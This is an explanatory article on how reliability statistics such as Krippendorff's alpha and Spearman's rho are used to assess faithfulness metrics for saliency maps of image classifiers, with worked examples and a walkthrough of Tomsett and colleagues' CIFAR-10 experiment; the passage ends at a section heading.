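# Psychometric reliability of saliency faithfulness metrics

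## Saliency maps, faithfulness metrics and the idea of a reliable test

A saliency map scores each feature of a model's input by how much it mattered to the output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the image. A faithfulness metric is a formula that scores how well the map reflects what the model used. Since 2019, researchers have checked these metrics with reliability coefficients, which psychologists developed to measure how consistent the results of a test are, such as a test of anxiety or arithmetic. They turned to psychology because there is no known correct map to compare against.

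### Why methods disagree about the same image

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that each saliency method, meaning a procedure that produces saliency maps, gives a different explanation for the same prediction. Much of the difference comes from what each method computes. For example, suppose a model's output is three times the brightness of one pixel plus the brightness of a second, and the two pixels have brightness 0.1 and 0.9. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel, is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which gives 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel now ranks higher. Neither map is wrong, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each pixel, while the product measures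 how much each pixel contributes to the current output.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, drew much the same distinction for deep networks. Their sensitivity maps, built from the size of the gradient, show which pixels would make the picture more or less like a car if they changed, not which pixels are evidence for a car in the picture as it is. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score into pixel shares that add up to it, with negative shares for evidence against the class. Deconvolution, an older method, discards the negative evidence during the backward pass.

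The obvious ways to decide which saliency map to believe are weak. Comparing a map with the object people see can mislead, because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue in *RISE* that a comparison with a human-drawn box around the car would penalise a map for correctly highlighting the road. Mathematical axioms are also insufficient. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a map with the same score on every pixel satisfies several of the proposed axioms and is useless.

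### The metrics

Most faithfulness metrics rest on a simple experiment: alter some pixels and record what happens to the model's output. The alteration is a perturbation. Samek and colleagues built a widely used metric this way, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Rank the pixels by saliency score, remove them one after another, and after each step note the probability the model gives to the class it first predicted. Write $f(x)$ for that probability on the intact image and $f(x_M^{(k)})$ for the probability after $k$ removals. Then

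$$\mathrm{AOPC}_M = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left[ f(x) - f(x_M^{(k)}) \right] \right\rangle$$

where $L$ is the number of removal steps and the angle brackets average over all the images in the dataset. (The divisor is $L+1$ because it counts the untouched image, whose drop is zero.) The letter $M$ stands for the order of removal. In MoRF order, most relevant first, a good map produces a steep fall in the output and so a high AOPC. In LeRF order, least relevant first, the early removals should hardly matter, and a low AOPC is good. Without the average over images, the formula scores a single map.

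*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a small model for a proof about other metrics, and its values can also illustrate AOPC. The model has four on-or-off features, treated here as pixels, and its output is 1.00 when all four are on. Map A scores pixels 1 to 4 as 12, 3, 2 and 1, so MoRF order removes them from 1 to 4. The output after each removal is 0.40, 0.30, 0 and 0, so the drops from the intact image are 0.60, 0.70, 1.00 and 1.00. They sum to 3.30, and dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.66. In LeRF order the outputs are 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0, the drops sum to 3.00, and the AOPC is 0.60.

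The other metric that matters for the reliability studies is the faithfulness correlation, F, which alters one pixel at a time and puts it back before touching the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed it on the grounds that a feature's "true" influence is rarely available, so the effect of removing the feature has to stand in for it. If $R_i$ is the saliency score of pixel $i$ and $x_i$ is the image with only that pixel altered, then for one image

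$$F_x = \rho(R, \Delta), \qquad \Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i)$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across pixels. The F of a whole method is the mean of $F_x$ over the dataset. A value of 1 means the scores are exactly proportional to the single-pixel drops, give or take a constant. Some papers use the name "faithfulness correlation" for a relative of F that removes random groups of pixels and compares each drop with the group's summed scores. With groups of one pixel the two are identical.

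On the toy image, the four single-pixel drops are 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Shanklin and colleagues compared three maps on their model. The metrics above give those maps the following scores.

| Map (scores for pixels 1 to 4) | AOPC, MoRF (high is good) | AOPC, LeRF (low is good) | F (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B (2, 4, 3, 1) | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.10 |
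| C (2, 1, 4, 3) | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.36 |

MoRF ranks map A first and map B last, and LeRF reverses the order. Like MoRF, F ranks map A first, but it swaps the other two. The example has no noise, so the disagreement can't be measurement error. It arises because the pixels interact. Removing pixel 3 or pixel 4 alone lowers the model's output only a little, but removing both takes it from 1.00 to 0.05. Map A matches the single-pixel effects perfectly and so ranks those two pixels last, which worsens its LeRF score.

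Shanklin and colleagues find similar reversals among three other criteria and conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A list of scores can be used to predict what each pixel does alone, to rank pixels, or to select a set of them, and different metrics test different uses. Some disagreement between metrics may therefore arise because they are designed to test different things, not because they are unreliable.

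Many later papers report deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, in place of AOPC. The deletion curve plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, most relevant first, and a small area under the curve is good. This is AOPC turned upside down. If $D$ is the average output over the $L$ removal steps, then for one image

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = \frac{L}{L+1}\,\bigl(f(x) - D\bigr)$$

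For map A, $D$ is 0.175, and four fifths of 0.825 is again 0.66. The insertion curve starts from an empty canvas and adds the most relevant pixels first, and a large area under this curve is good. Gevaert and colleagues note that adding the top $k$ pixels leaves the same picture as removing all the others. An insertion curve is therefore a LeRF curve read backwards, but only if both experiments fill in the missing pixels the same way, which they usually don't.

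### What goes in place of a removed pixel

A classifier needs a number at every position of its input, so removing a pixel means choosing a value to replace it. Samek and colleagues overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Tomsett and colleagues replaced one pixel at a time and tried both the dataset mean and random colours. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image as the starting canvas for insertion. They chose blur for insertion because a classifier may mistake an oval patch of the image on a plain canvas for a balloon, and a blurred canvas creates fewer such sharp edges. They considered blur too weak for deletion, because a good classifier can make up for a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov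 and Igel, 2026) still follows this pairing, with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the value that replaces the altered patches among the settings that affect the scores of perturbation metrics, along with the size of the patches and whether one tracks the predicted class or the correct one. It is less clear how much the replacement value changes the ranking of saliency methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six methods under deletion and insertion varied with the replacement value, but reports that this finding did not entirely hold with more methods and a wider range of replacements.

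A worse problem, which no choice of colour obviously solves, is that a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and a model's output on such an out-of-distribution input may be close to arbitrary. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact images to 0.5% on the altered ones, but new networks of the same design trained on altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first network's collapse must have been due in good part to the unfamiliar look of its input. How much is hard to say, since the retrained networks may rely on cues that the first one never used.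 A fall in output after a pixel is removed could therefore mean that the pixel mattered or that the hole made the input too unlike the training data.

Researchers have some partial remedies. Gevaert and colleagues stop after removing 15% of the pixels, before the image has changed too much. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion over insertion for a similar reason, since deletion starts from the real image while its version of insertion starts from a black one.

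Hooker and colleagues propose a more drastic remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). It replaces the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures how far their accuracy falls. Because that accuracy is measured over a whole dataset altered using one method's maps, ROAR gives a score for the method but none for individual maps.

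Gevaert and colleagues object that a network retrained for ROAR can use other parts of the image, so ROAR measures what is informative in the data rather than what the original model relied on. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores have a persistent bias connected with how blurry the saliency maps are.

### Observed scores and true scores

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can inspect. Classical test theory, the textbook account of how they do it, writes a person's observed score on a test as

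$$X = T + E$$

The true score $T$ is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test, with no memory of earlier attempts. The error $E$ is the difference between this one result and that average, caused by things like a noisy room or a lucky guess. If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores, the variances add, giving $\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)$. Reliability, loosely the consistency of a measurement, is defined as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, $\mathrm{Var}(T)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$.

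Since $T$ is out of sight, this fraction looks impossible to compute. The way round is to measure twice. Suppose the same people take two equivalent versions of a test, with scores $X_1 = T + E_1$ and $X_2 = T + E_2$, where the errors are unrelated and equally large on average. All that the two sets of scores share is $T$, so their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ and their correlation is

$$\rho(X_1, X_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

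which is the reliability. If observed scores have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 20 of it, the two versions will correlate at 0.8. A psychologist who sees only the 0.8 can work back to the share of error without ever seeing a true score. Two markers of one exam can do the same job as two versions of it, if their errors are independent.

A test is valid if it captures the property it is meant to capture, and a "true score" need not reflect that property. Measuring an adult's head with a tape measure gives nearly the same number every time, so it is highly reliable, but it is close to worthless as a test of intelligence. Any constant bias in a test becomes part of $T$, so repeating the test can't reveal it. However, a valid metric has to be reliable, because scores that consist mostly of error can't track the property of interest. Tomsett and colleagues take this principle from the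 psychological literature.

Checking the validity of a faithfulness metric directly would require the true saliency map for an image and a model. Like a person's true score on a test, that map is unknown, and saliency methods are themselves attempts to estimate it. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create true maps by generating images with fixed rules, so that they knew the relevant pixels in advance. This forced them to use very simple models, and the results gave little indication of what happened with a more complex one. They therefore assessed reliability instead, using coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, and found that common metrics scored poorly.

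## How the three reliability checks are computed

In a typical reliability study in psychology, several psychologists each give the same patient the same set of tests. Tomsett and colleagues apply this design to saliency maps. The neural network takes the place of the patient, the saliency methods are the tests, and the faithfulness metric provides the scores. Each image corresponds to one psychologist, or rater, because it yields a score for every saliency method, just as a psychologist gets a score for every test.

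They call the analogy to psychological testing imperfect and use it mainly to choose suitable statistics. Psychologists usually estimate four kinds of reliability, and three of them apply to saliency metrics. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently a metric ranks the saliency methods from image to image. Inter-method reliability is how closely a metric's scores for different saliency methods rise and fall together across images. Internal consistency reliability is how much different metrics agree about which of a saliency method's maps are more faithful.

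Tomsett's team leaves out test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs of one test. They reason that the saliency methods and the fixed model are both deterministic, so a second run would produce the same map.

A metric that fills the removed pixels with random colours can give the same map a different score on a second run. Gevaert and colleagues measured this kind of noise for Sensitivity-n, a metric related to F that removes random groups of n pixels. They scored 256 images 100 times each and divided the variance among repeats of the same image by the total variance. In classical test theory this ratio is $\mathrm{Var}(E)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$, so subtracting it from 1 gives a test-retest reliability, although Gevaert and colleagues don't use the term.

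### One block of scores

All three checks use the same data, a three-dimensional array indexed by image, saliency method and metric. Each cell holds one metric's score for one method's map of one image. The invented example below has four images, three saliency methods (A, B and C) and two metrics, AOPC in MoRF order and the faithfulness correlation F. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

| Image | AOPC, method A | AOPC, method B | AOPC, method C | F, method A | F, method B | F, method C |
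|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Each check takes a flat slice of the block and compares either its rows or its columns.

| Check | Slice | Comparison | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | One metric: images by methods | Rows, after turning each into a ranking of the methods | Krippendorff's alpha |
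| Inter-method | One metric: images by methods | Columns, one per method | Spearman's rho |
| Internal consistency | One method: images by metrics | Columns, one per metric | Spearman's rho |

Inter-rater and inter-method reliability therefore use exactly the same numbers, which they read in different directions.

### Inter-rater reliability: alpha on rankings

Tomsett's team check whether a metric is consistent across images by comparing the order in which it ranks the methods on each image. They don't use how much its scores vary, because some images may be harder to explain than others, in which case the scores should vary. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) gives a practical reason for caring about this order. If a metric ranks the methods the same way on nearly all the test images, it will very probably rank them that way on a new one, so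 a user can choose a method with some confidence.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among the raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were randomly reassigned. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example that shows how much the correction for chance matters. Two observers label ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 labels are 0, randomly shuffled labels would agree about 56% of the time. The observed disagreement is 0.40 and the expected disagreement is 0.442, so alpha is only 0.095.

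With two labels, a pair of ratings either matches or doesn't. Rankings need a graded measure, because placing a method first on one image and third on another is a worse disagreement than placing it first and second. For ordinal data such as ranks, Krippendorff defines the squared difference between ranks $c$ and $k$ as

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

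where $n_g$ is the number of times rank $g$ occurs in the data. The formula looks forbidding, but it becomes very simple for full rankings. If $N$ images each rank the methods without ties, every rank occurs $N$ times, and the squared difference is $N^2(c-k)^2$. The factor $N^2$ appears in both $D_o$ and $D_e$ and cancels, which leaves the ordinary squared gap between the ranks. Gevaert's team treat their rankings as ordinal data in this way. So do Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*.

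Ranking the AOPC scores in each row of the invented block gives the following.

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

To find $D_o$, take each method in turn and compare its ranks on every pair of images. Four images make six pairs. Method A has ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1, so three of the pairs differ by one rank and the squared gaps sum to 3. Method C has ranks 3, 3, 3 and 2, which also gives 3. Method B moves around more. Its ranks are 2, 2, 1 and 3, so four pairs differ by one rank and one pair differs by two, for a sum of 8. Over all 18 comparisons,

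$$D_o = \frac{3 + 8 + 3}{18} = 0.778$$

For $D_e$, put all twelve ranks in one pool and forget which method and image each came from. The pool holds four 1s, four 2s and four 3s, and it contains 66 possible pairs. Sixteen of these pair a 1 with a 2, sixteen pair a 2 with a 3, and sixteen pair a 1 with a 3. The rest are identical. The squared gaps sum to $16 \times 1 + 16 \times 1 + 16 \times 4 = 96$, so

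$$D_e = \frac{96}{66} = 1.455, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.778}{1.455} = 0.465$$

Software for alpha treats one side of the table as the raters and the other as the things they rate. Here the raters are the images and the things rated are the saliency methods. If someone enters the table the wrong way round, the program treats the methods as raters who disagree completely about every image, since no two methods share a rank. For four images and three methods, alpha is then −0.375 whatever the rankings are.

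Alpha is also related to the variance ratio that defines reliability in classical test theory. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper about a software package of that name, starts from a model in which each score is an overall mean plus an effect of the thing rated plus random error. Under this model, alpha with squared gaps estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

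where $\sigma_\tau^2$ is the variance of the effects and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the errors. This is the ratio $\mathrm{Var}(T)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$ in different notation. Applied to saliency methods, it is the share of the variation in ranks that comes from stable differences between the methods. The model fits rankings only loosely, because the ranks within an image always add up to the same total and so can't vary independently.

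### Alpha and the average rank correlation

Spearman's rho, the statistic for the other two checks, is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 if two lists put $n$ items in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Without ties, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the gap between an item's two ranks.

Rho can also compare the rankings from two images. In the example, images 1 and 2 have identical rankings, so their rho is 1. Each of them has a rho of 0.5 with image 3 and with image 4. Images 3 and 4 have a rho of −0.5. The mean over the six pairs is 0.417, not far from the alpha of 0.465.

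The closeness is no accident. Write $r$ for the mean rho over all pairs of images, $N$ for the number of images and $M$ for the number of methods. For rankings without ties,

$$\alpha = r + \frac{1-r}{NM}$$

The derivation below works from the definitions of alpha and rho, not from a published source. Let $V$ be the variance of the ranks 1 to $M$, which is the same for every image. If two images' rankings correlate at $\rho$, the mean squared gap between their ranks is $V + V - 2\rho V$, or $2V(1-\rho)$. Averaging this over all pairs of images gives

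$$D_o = 2V(1-r)$$

For $D_e$, imagine drawing two ranks from the pool of $NM$. If the same entry could come up twice, the expected squared gap would be $2V$. One in $NM$ of these draws would pair an entry with itself and contribute a gap of zero. Alpha leaves those draws out, which raises the average slightly:

$$D_e = 2V\,\frac{NM}{NM-1}$$

Dividing $D_o$ by $D_e$ cancels $V$, so

$$\alpha = 1 - (1-r)\,\frac{NM-1}{NM} = r + \frac{1-r}{NM}$$

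In the example this is $0.417 + 0.583/12$, which is 0.465 again.

The second term shrinks quickly as the number of images grows. With 100 images and 12 methods, it is below 0.001 for any positive $r$. A faithfulness metric's alpha is therefore approximately the average rank correlation between its rankings of the methods on two randomly chosen images.

The identity also settles how low alpha can go, a point on which the papers differ. Fresz and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1, while Gomez and Mouchère put the lower end at minus infinity. Two images can rank the methods in exactly opposite orders, but a third image can't be the opposite of both. In general, the mean correlation among $N$ rankings can't fall below $-1/(N-1)$, so without ties the lowest possible alpha is

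$$-\frac{M-1}{M(N-1)}$$

With three methods, the lowest possible alpha is −0.67 for two images and −0.007 for 100 images. A clearly negative alpha is therefore impossible on a test set of any reasonable size, and getting one would suggest a mistake in the calculation rather than systematic disagreement, which is how Tomsett et al. interpret negative values.

### Ties

Most faithfulness metrics return decimals, so two methods rarely get exactly the same score on an image. Ties can easily occur with metrics that return whole numbers. For example, Gevaert's team introduce one that counts the fewest pixels whose removal changes the predicted class.

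Tied methods are usually given the average of the ranks they would have filled. Suppose methods A and B had tied on image 1 in the example, so that its ranks were 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The ranks would no longer occur equally often, so Krippendorff's ordinal function would no longer be a simple multiple of the squared gap. That function gives an alpha of 0.397, while the plain squared gap, which Hughes lists as the function for ordinal data, gives 0.409. The formula based on the mean rho gives 0.424. The identity is therefore only approximate when there are ties, and two programs can return slightly different values from the same data.

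Breaking ties by the order in which the methods appear in the file, as a simple sorting routine may do, would be a worse mistake. A metric that gave every method the same score on every image would then produce identical rankings and an alpha of 1.

### Inter-method reliability

Inter-method reliability uses the columns of the same slice. For each pair of saliency methods, Tomsett's team calculate Spearman's rho between the two lists of scores over the images, then average over the pairs. Because rho compares the order of scores within each column, the check measures whether methods agree on which images score well, not which methods score well.

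The AOPC scores of method A in the invented block, from image 1 to image 4, are 0.60, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.45. Ranked from highest to lowest, they come 2nd, 4th, 1st and 3rd. Method C's scores fall in exactly the same order, so the rho for A and C is 1. Method B's scores come 2nd, 3rd, 1st and 4th. Compared with either of the others, two images have moved by one place, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

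The mean of 1, 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.87.

The same twelve numbers give an inter-method reliability of 0.87 and an alpha of 0.465. A metric can do well on either check and badly on the other because the two coefficients respond to different changes in the data. Adding 0.6 to all three AOPC scores of image 2, as if it were much easier to explain, doesn't change how the methods rank on that image. Alpha stays at 0.465, while the mean inter-method correlation rises to 1. Adding 0.2 to all of method A's scores doesn't change the order of the images within each column, so the inter-method correlations stay the same. But method A now comes first on every image, and alpha rises to 0.771.

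Fresz's team suggest using the inter-method check when a metric is meant to find images or classes that are especially difficult for a given model. If the difficulty comes from the image and the model, the metric should flag the same images whichever saliency method produced the maps. A high mean rho would support this use, but it would help very little in choosing a saliency method.

### Internal consistency reliability

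The internal consistency check compares two metrics over the images for a single saliency method. Spearman's rho is convenient here because it compares how the metrics rank the images, so it doesn't matter that AOPC and F have different scales.

For method A, AOPC ranks the images 2, 4, 1, 3 and F ranks them 1, 4, 2, 3. Two images differ by one place each, so rho is 0.8. For method B, AOPC ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4 and F ranks them 4, 1, 3, 2. Every image differs by two places, so the squared differences sum to 16 and rho is −0.6. For method C, only two images differ, by two places each, so rho is 0.2.

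Tomsett's team report the correlation separately for each saliency method, while Gevaert's team average it over the methods. In the example, AOPC and F agree well on method A's maps and conflict on method B's, but the average correlation of 0.13 would make them look nearly unrelated.

Lower scores are better for AOPC in LeRF order, so if it agrees with a metric where higher scores are better, the correlation will be negative unless one first flips the sign of one set of scores. A metric's direction doesn't affect alpha, because alpha compares rankings from a single metric, and reversing every ranking leaves their agreement unchanged.

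Internal consistency measures how closely two metrics' scores correlate across the maps of each saliency method, not whether the metrics rank the methods in the same order. In the invented block, the mean AOPC scores of methods A, B and C are 0.53, 0.45 and 0.33, and their mean F scores are 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07, so both metrics give the same overall order despite an average correlation of 0.13. Two metrics can also correlate strongly across the maps of each method but rank different methods first. To compare the metrics' results for the methods, one could calculate alpha with the metrics as raters, an option that Fresz's team mention but don't pursue.

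### Confidence intervals

Researchers usually compute a confidence interval for alpha by bootstrapping. Gomez and Mouchère start with a table that has a row for each image and a column for each method. They draw the same number of rows from it with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate alpha for the new table and repeat the process 5,000 times. The spread of the results estimates how much alpha would vary with a different sample of images. Tomsett's team use 10,000 resamples and report 99.9% intervals.

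The four images in the worked example give only 256 possible ordered draws, so we can compute alpha for all of them. If the draw is images 1, 3, 3 and 4, alpha falls to 0.313. If it contains only images 1 and 2, alpha is 1. Over all the draws, the middle 90% of values run from 0.31 to 1.00, so we can learn almost nothing about the metric from four images. Resampling also raises alpha slightly, because copies of the same image agree perfectly. This effect is negligible with a few hundred images.

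An interval also depends on what the program resamples. Hughes's procedure resamples the things rated, not the raters, and holds $D_e$ fixed. In saliency data the things rated are the methods, so the interval would show how alpha might change with a different set of methods. With only three or four methods to draw from, it would be very rough. Resampling images can give an extremely narrow interval if there are thousands of them, but that interval doesn't show how alpha might change if someone added a new method.

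In Hughes's simulations, a bootstrap procedure that Krippendorff recommended produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. In one case, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) finds that both the customary estimate of alpha and its interval have substantial drawbacks in smaller samples.

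### Cut-offs

Tomsett's team note that a low alpha has no strict definition, but that many people treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. That figure is close to Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. When alpha is reported with an interval, it makes sense to compare the whole interval with the cut-off. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a teaching text, gives an example with an alpha of 0.634 and an interval from 0.618 to 0.650, which is entirely below 0.667.

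These numbers come from content analysis, in which people read texts or watch broadcasts and sort what they find into categories. Alpha was developed in that field, and *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed it as the standard measure there because it works with any number of observers, any type of scale and incomplete data. The figure of 0.8 goes back to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when the coding is less reliable than that. It is a rule of thumb from experience with human coders and does not follow from the formula for alpha.

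Other authors use different thresholds. Hughes calls agreement "moderate" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "substantial" from 0.6 to 0.8, but adds that the right threshold may depend on the context. The worked example's 0.465 is therefore moderate on his scale and unreliable by the standard of Tomsett's team. In a pilot run on 64 ImageNet images, Gevaert and colleagues discarded only metrics with an alpha below 0.3.

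Suppose a metric ranks two saliency methods on each of a large number of images, and the same method comes first on a share $p$ of them. Any two images' rankings are then either identical or opposite, and the average correlation is $(2p-1)^2$. To reach the alpha cut-off of 0.65, the same method must come first on about 90% of the images, and to reach the cut-off of 0.8, on about 95%. If one method comes first on 75% of the images, alpha is only 0.25.

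## The first experiment, on one image classifier

Tomsett's team tried the three checks on a single neural network and a handful of saliency methods. They kept the experiment small so that they could examine the metrics closely without the complication of different models and datasets. The paper appeared online in 2019 and in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in 2020.

The network classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, horse and truck. Tomsett and colleagues used an ordinary convolutional network, with three blocks of two convolutional layers each and a final layer that outputs a probability for every class. They trained it on 45,000 images, used another 5,000 to decide when to stop training, and ran the experiment on the 10,000 test images. The network classified 86% of the test images correctly.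 They set its bias terms (constants added within each layer) to zero because these cause difficulties for saliency methods that pass relevance backwards through the layers.

They compared four saliency methods:

- Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by the size of its gradient, using the largest value among the three colour channels.
- Gradient times input, on this network, gives the same maps as one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.
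- Deep Taylor decomposition passes the class score backwards layer by layer and divides it among the pixels.
- SHAP, here in a version for deep networks called DeepSHAP, compares the network's internal activity on an image with its activity on reference images.

Gradient times input and SHAP can give a pixel a negative score, which marks it as evidence against the class. The other two methods give only positive scores or zero.

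A fifth set of maps came from a Sobel edge detector, a filter that marks places where brightness changes sharply. Its maps look much like those of several real saliency methods, but it uses only the image and not the network. A good faithfulness metric should therefore give it poor scores.

The team scored the maps with AOPC in both orders and with F, replacing pixels once with the dataset mean and once with random colours. They altered single pixels because using larger squares would have required an assumption about the size of the features in the images. Relative to image size, the altered areas are similar to those in earlier work. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the 9-by-9 squares that Samek's team altered are about 0.16% of an ImageNet image at the usual size.

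The team computed AOPC over 100 removals, about a tenth of each image. Removing almost any pixels may lower the output a little, so they also removed pixels in 100 random orders and used the average score as a baseline.

Computing F in full would have required running the network once for every pixel of every image, which was too much computation, so the team chose 100 of the 1,024 pixel positions at random and altered those same positions in every image. Sampling pixels adds noise to F. If the true correlation is near zero, an estimate from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1, and the mean F of every method was close to zero. Some of the unreliability of F in the results below may therefore come from the sampling and not from the metric itself.

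### Rankings over the whole test set

The method with the best mean score over the 10,000 images depended on how the team replaced the pixels. In MoRF order, gradient times input had the best AOPC with the dataset mean, but SHAP had the best with random colours. Sensitivity analysis did better than deep Taylor decomposition with random colours, but the two were indistinguishable with the mean. The ranking by F also changed with the replacement, although the edge detector came last both times.

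In LeRF order, both replacements gave the same ranking, which was roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition had the best scores. SHAP came third and gradient times input came last, and both did worse than removing pixels at random. A user who relied on the LeRF scores would therefore prefer maps that contain no information about the network to maps from SHAP.

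Scores also varied a great deal between images, which the means did not show. The 95% confidence intervals around the means were barely visible on the team's plots, but only because the test set was large. With 10,000 images, such an interval extends about 2% of a standard deviation to either side of the mean, however much the individual scores vary. Earlier papers had reported only the means. In a version of the paper presented in September 2019, Tomsett and colleagues had already pointed out that a method's score varies widely from image to image and depends partly on the class of the image.

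### Rankings image by image

The team computed Krippendorff's alpha with and without the edge detector. The table gives both alphas for F and for AOPC after 20 and 100 removals.

| Metric | Dataset mean, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Dataset mean, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 removals | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
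| AOPC, MoRF, 100 removals | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 removals | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 removals | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for these values extend no more than 0.02 either way. The highest value, 0.48, is well below the 0.65 cut-off, and Tomsett and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics will rank saliency maps consistently on new test images.

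With this many images, alpha is practically equal to the average rank correlation between two images. An alpha of 0.48 is therefore close to the correlation between the rankings A, B, C, D, E and C, B, A, E, D, which is 0.5. These rankings have the same top three methods, but the best method in each is third in the other. For F without the edge detector, alpha is 0.04, so the ranking on one image is of almost no use for predicting the ranking on another.

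Alpha rises with the number of removed pixels in both orders. In MoRF order, with the dataset mean and the edge detector, it goes from 0.29 after 20 removals to 0.42 after 60 and 0.48 after 100. The paper doesn't explain the rise. It may occur because AOPC averages over all the removals so far, so a longer run depends less on any single step. The rise slows by the end, and the last 20 removals add only 0.02.

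The effect of random colours is harder to understand. They sharply reduce alpha for MoRF, which the team suggest may be due to the extra randomness, but increase it for LeRF. The team call this increase puzzling at 20 and 40 removals, and their figures show a smaller increase up to 100. For F, random colours lower alpha if the edge detector is included and raise it if not. These increases mean that added randomness can't be the whole explanation.

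According to the team, including the edge detector also raises alpha, because the metrics rank it more consistently than they rank the real saliency methods. The increase is clear for MoRF, and for F with the dataset mean. For LeRF, the detector makes almost no difference, and after 20 removals with random colours it lowers alpha slightly.

Adding a method that nearly always comes last can raise alpha a lot without making the metric any better at comparing the others. Suppose the four real methods come in a random order on every image, so that their alpha is 0, and the edge detector always comes last. The formula for Spearman's rho then gives an average correlation of 0.5 for the five together. More generally, if the four have an average correlation of $r$, adding a method that always comes last raises it to

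$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

In the MoRF results for 100 removals with the dataset mean, $r$ is 0.37, so an edge detector that came last on every image would have raised alpha to about 0.69. The metric would then have passed the 0.65 cut-off, even though it ranked the real methods no more consistently than before. The actual alpha was 0.48, so the detector can't have come last on every image. The columns without the edge detector are the relevant ones for choosing among real saliency methods, and their highest alpha is 0.37.

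### Agreement across methods and between metrics

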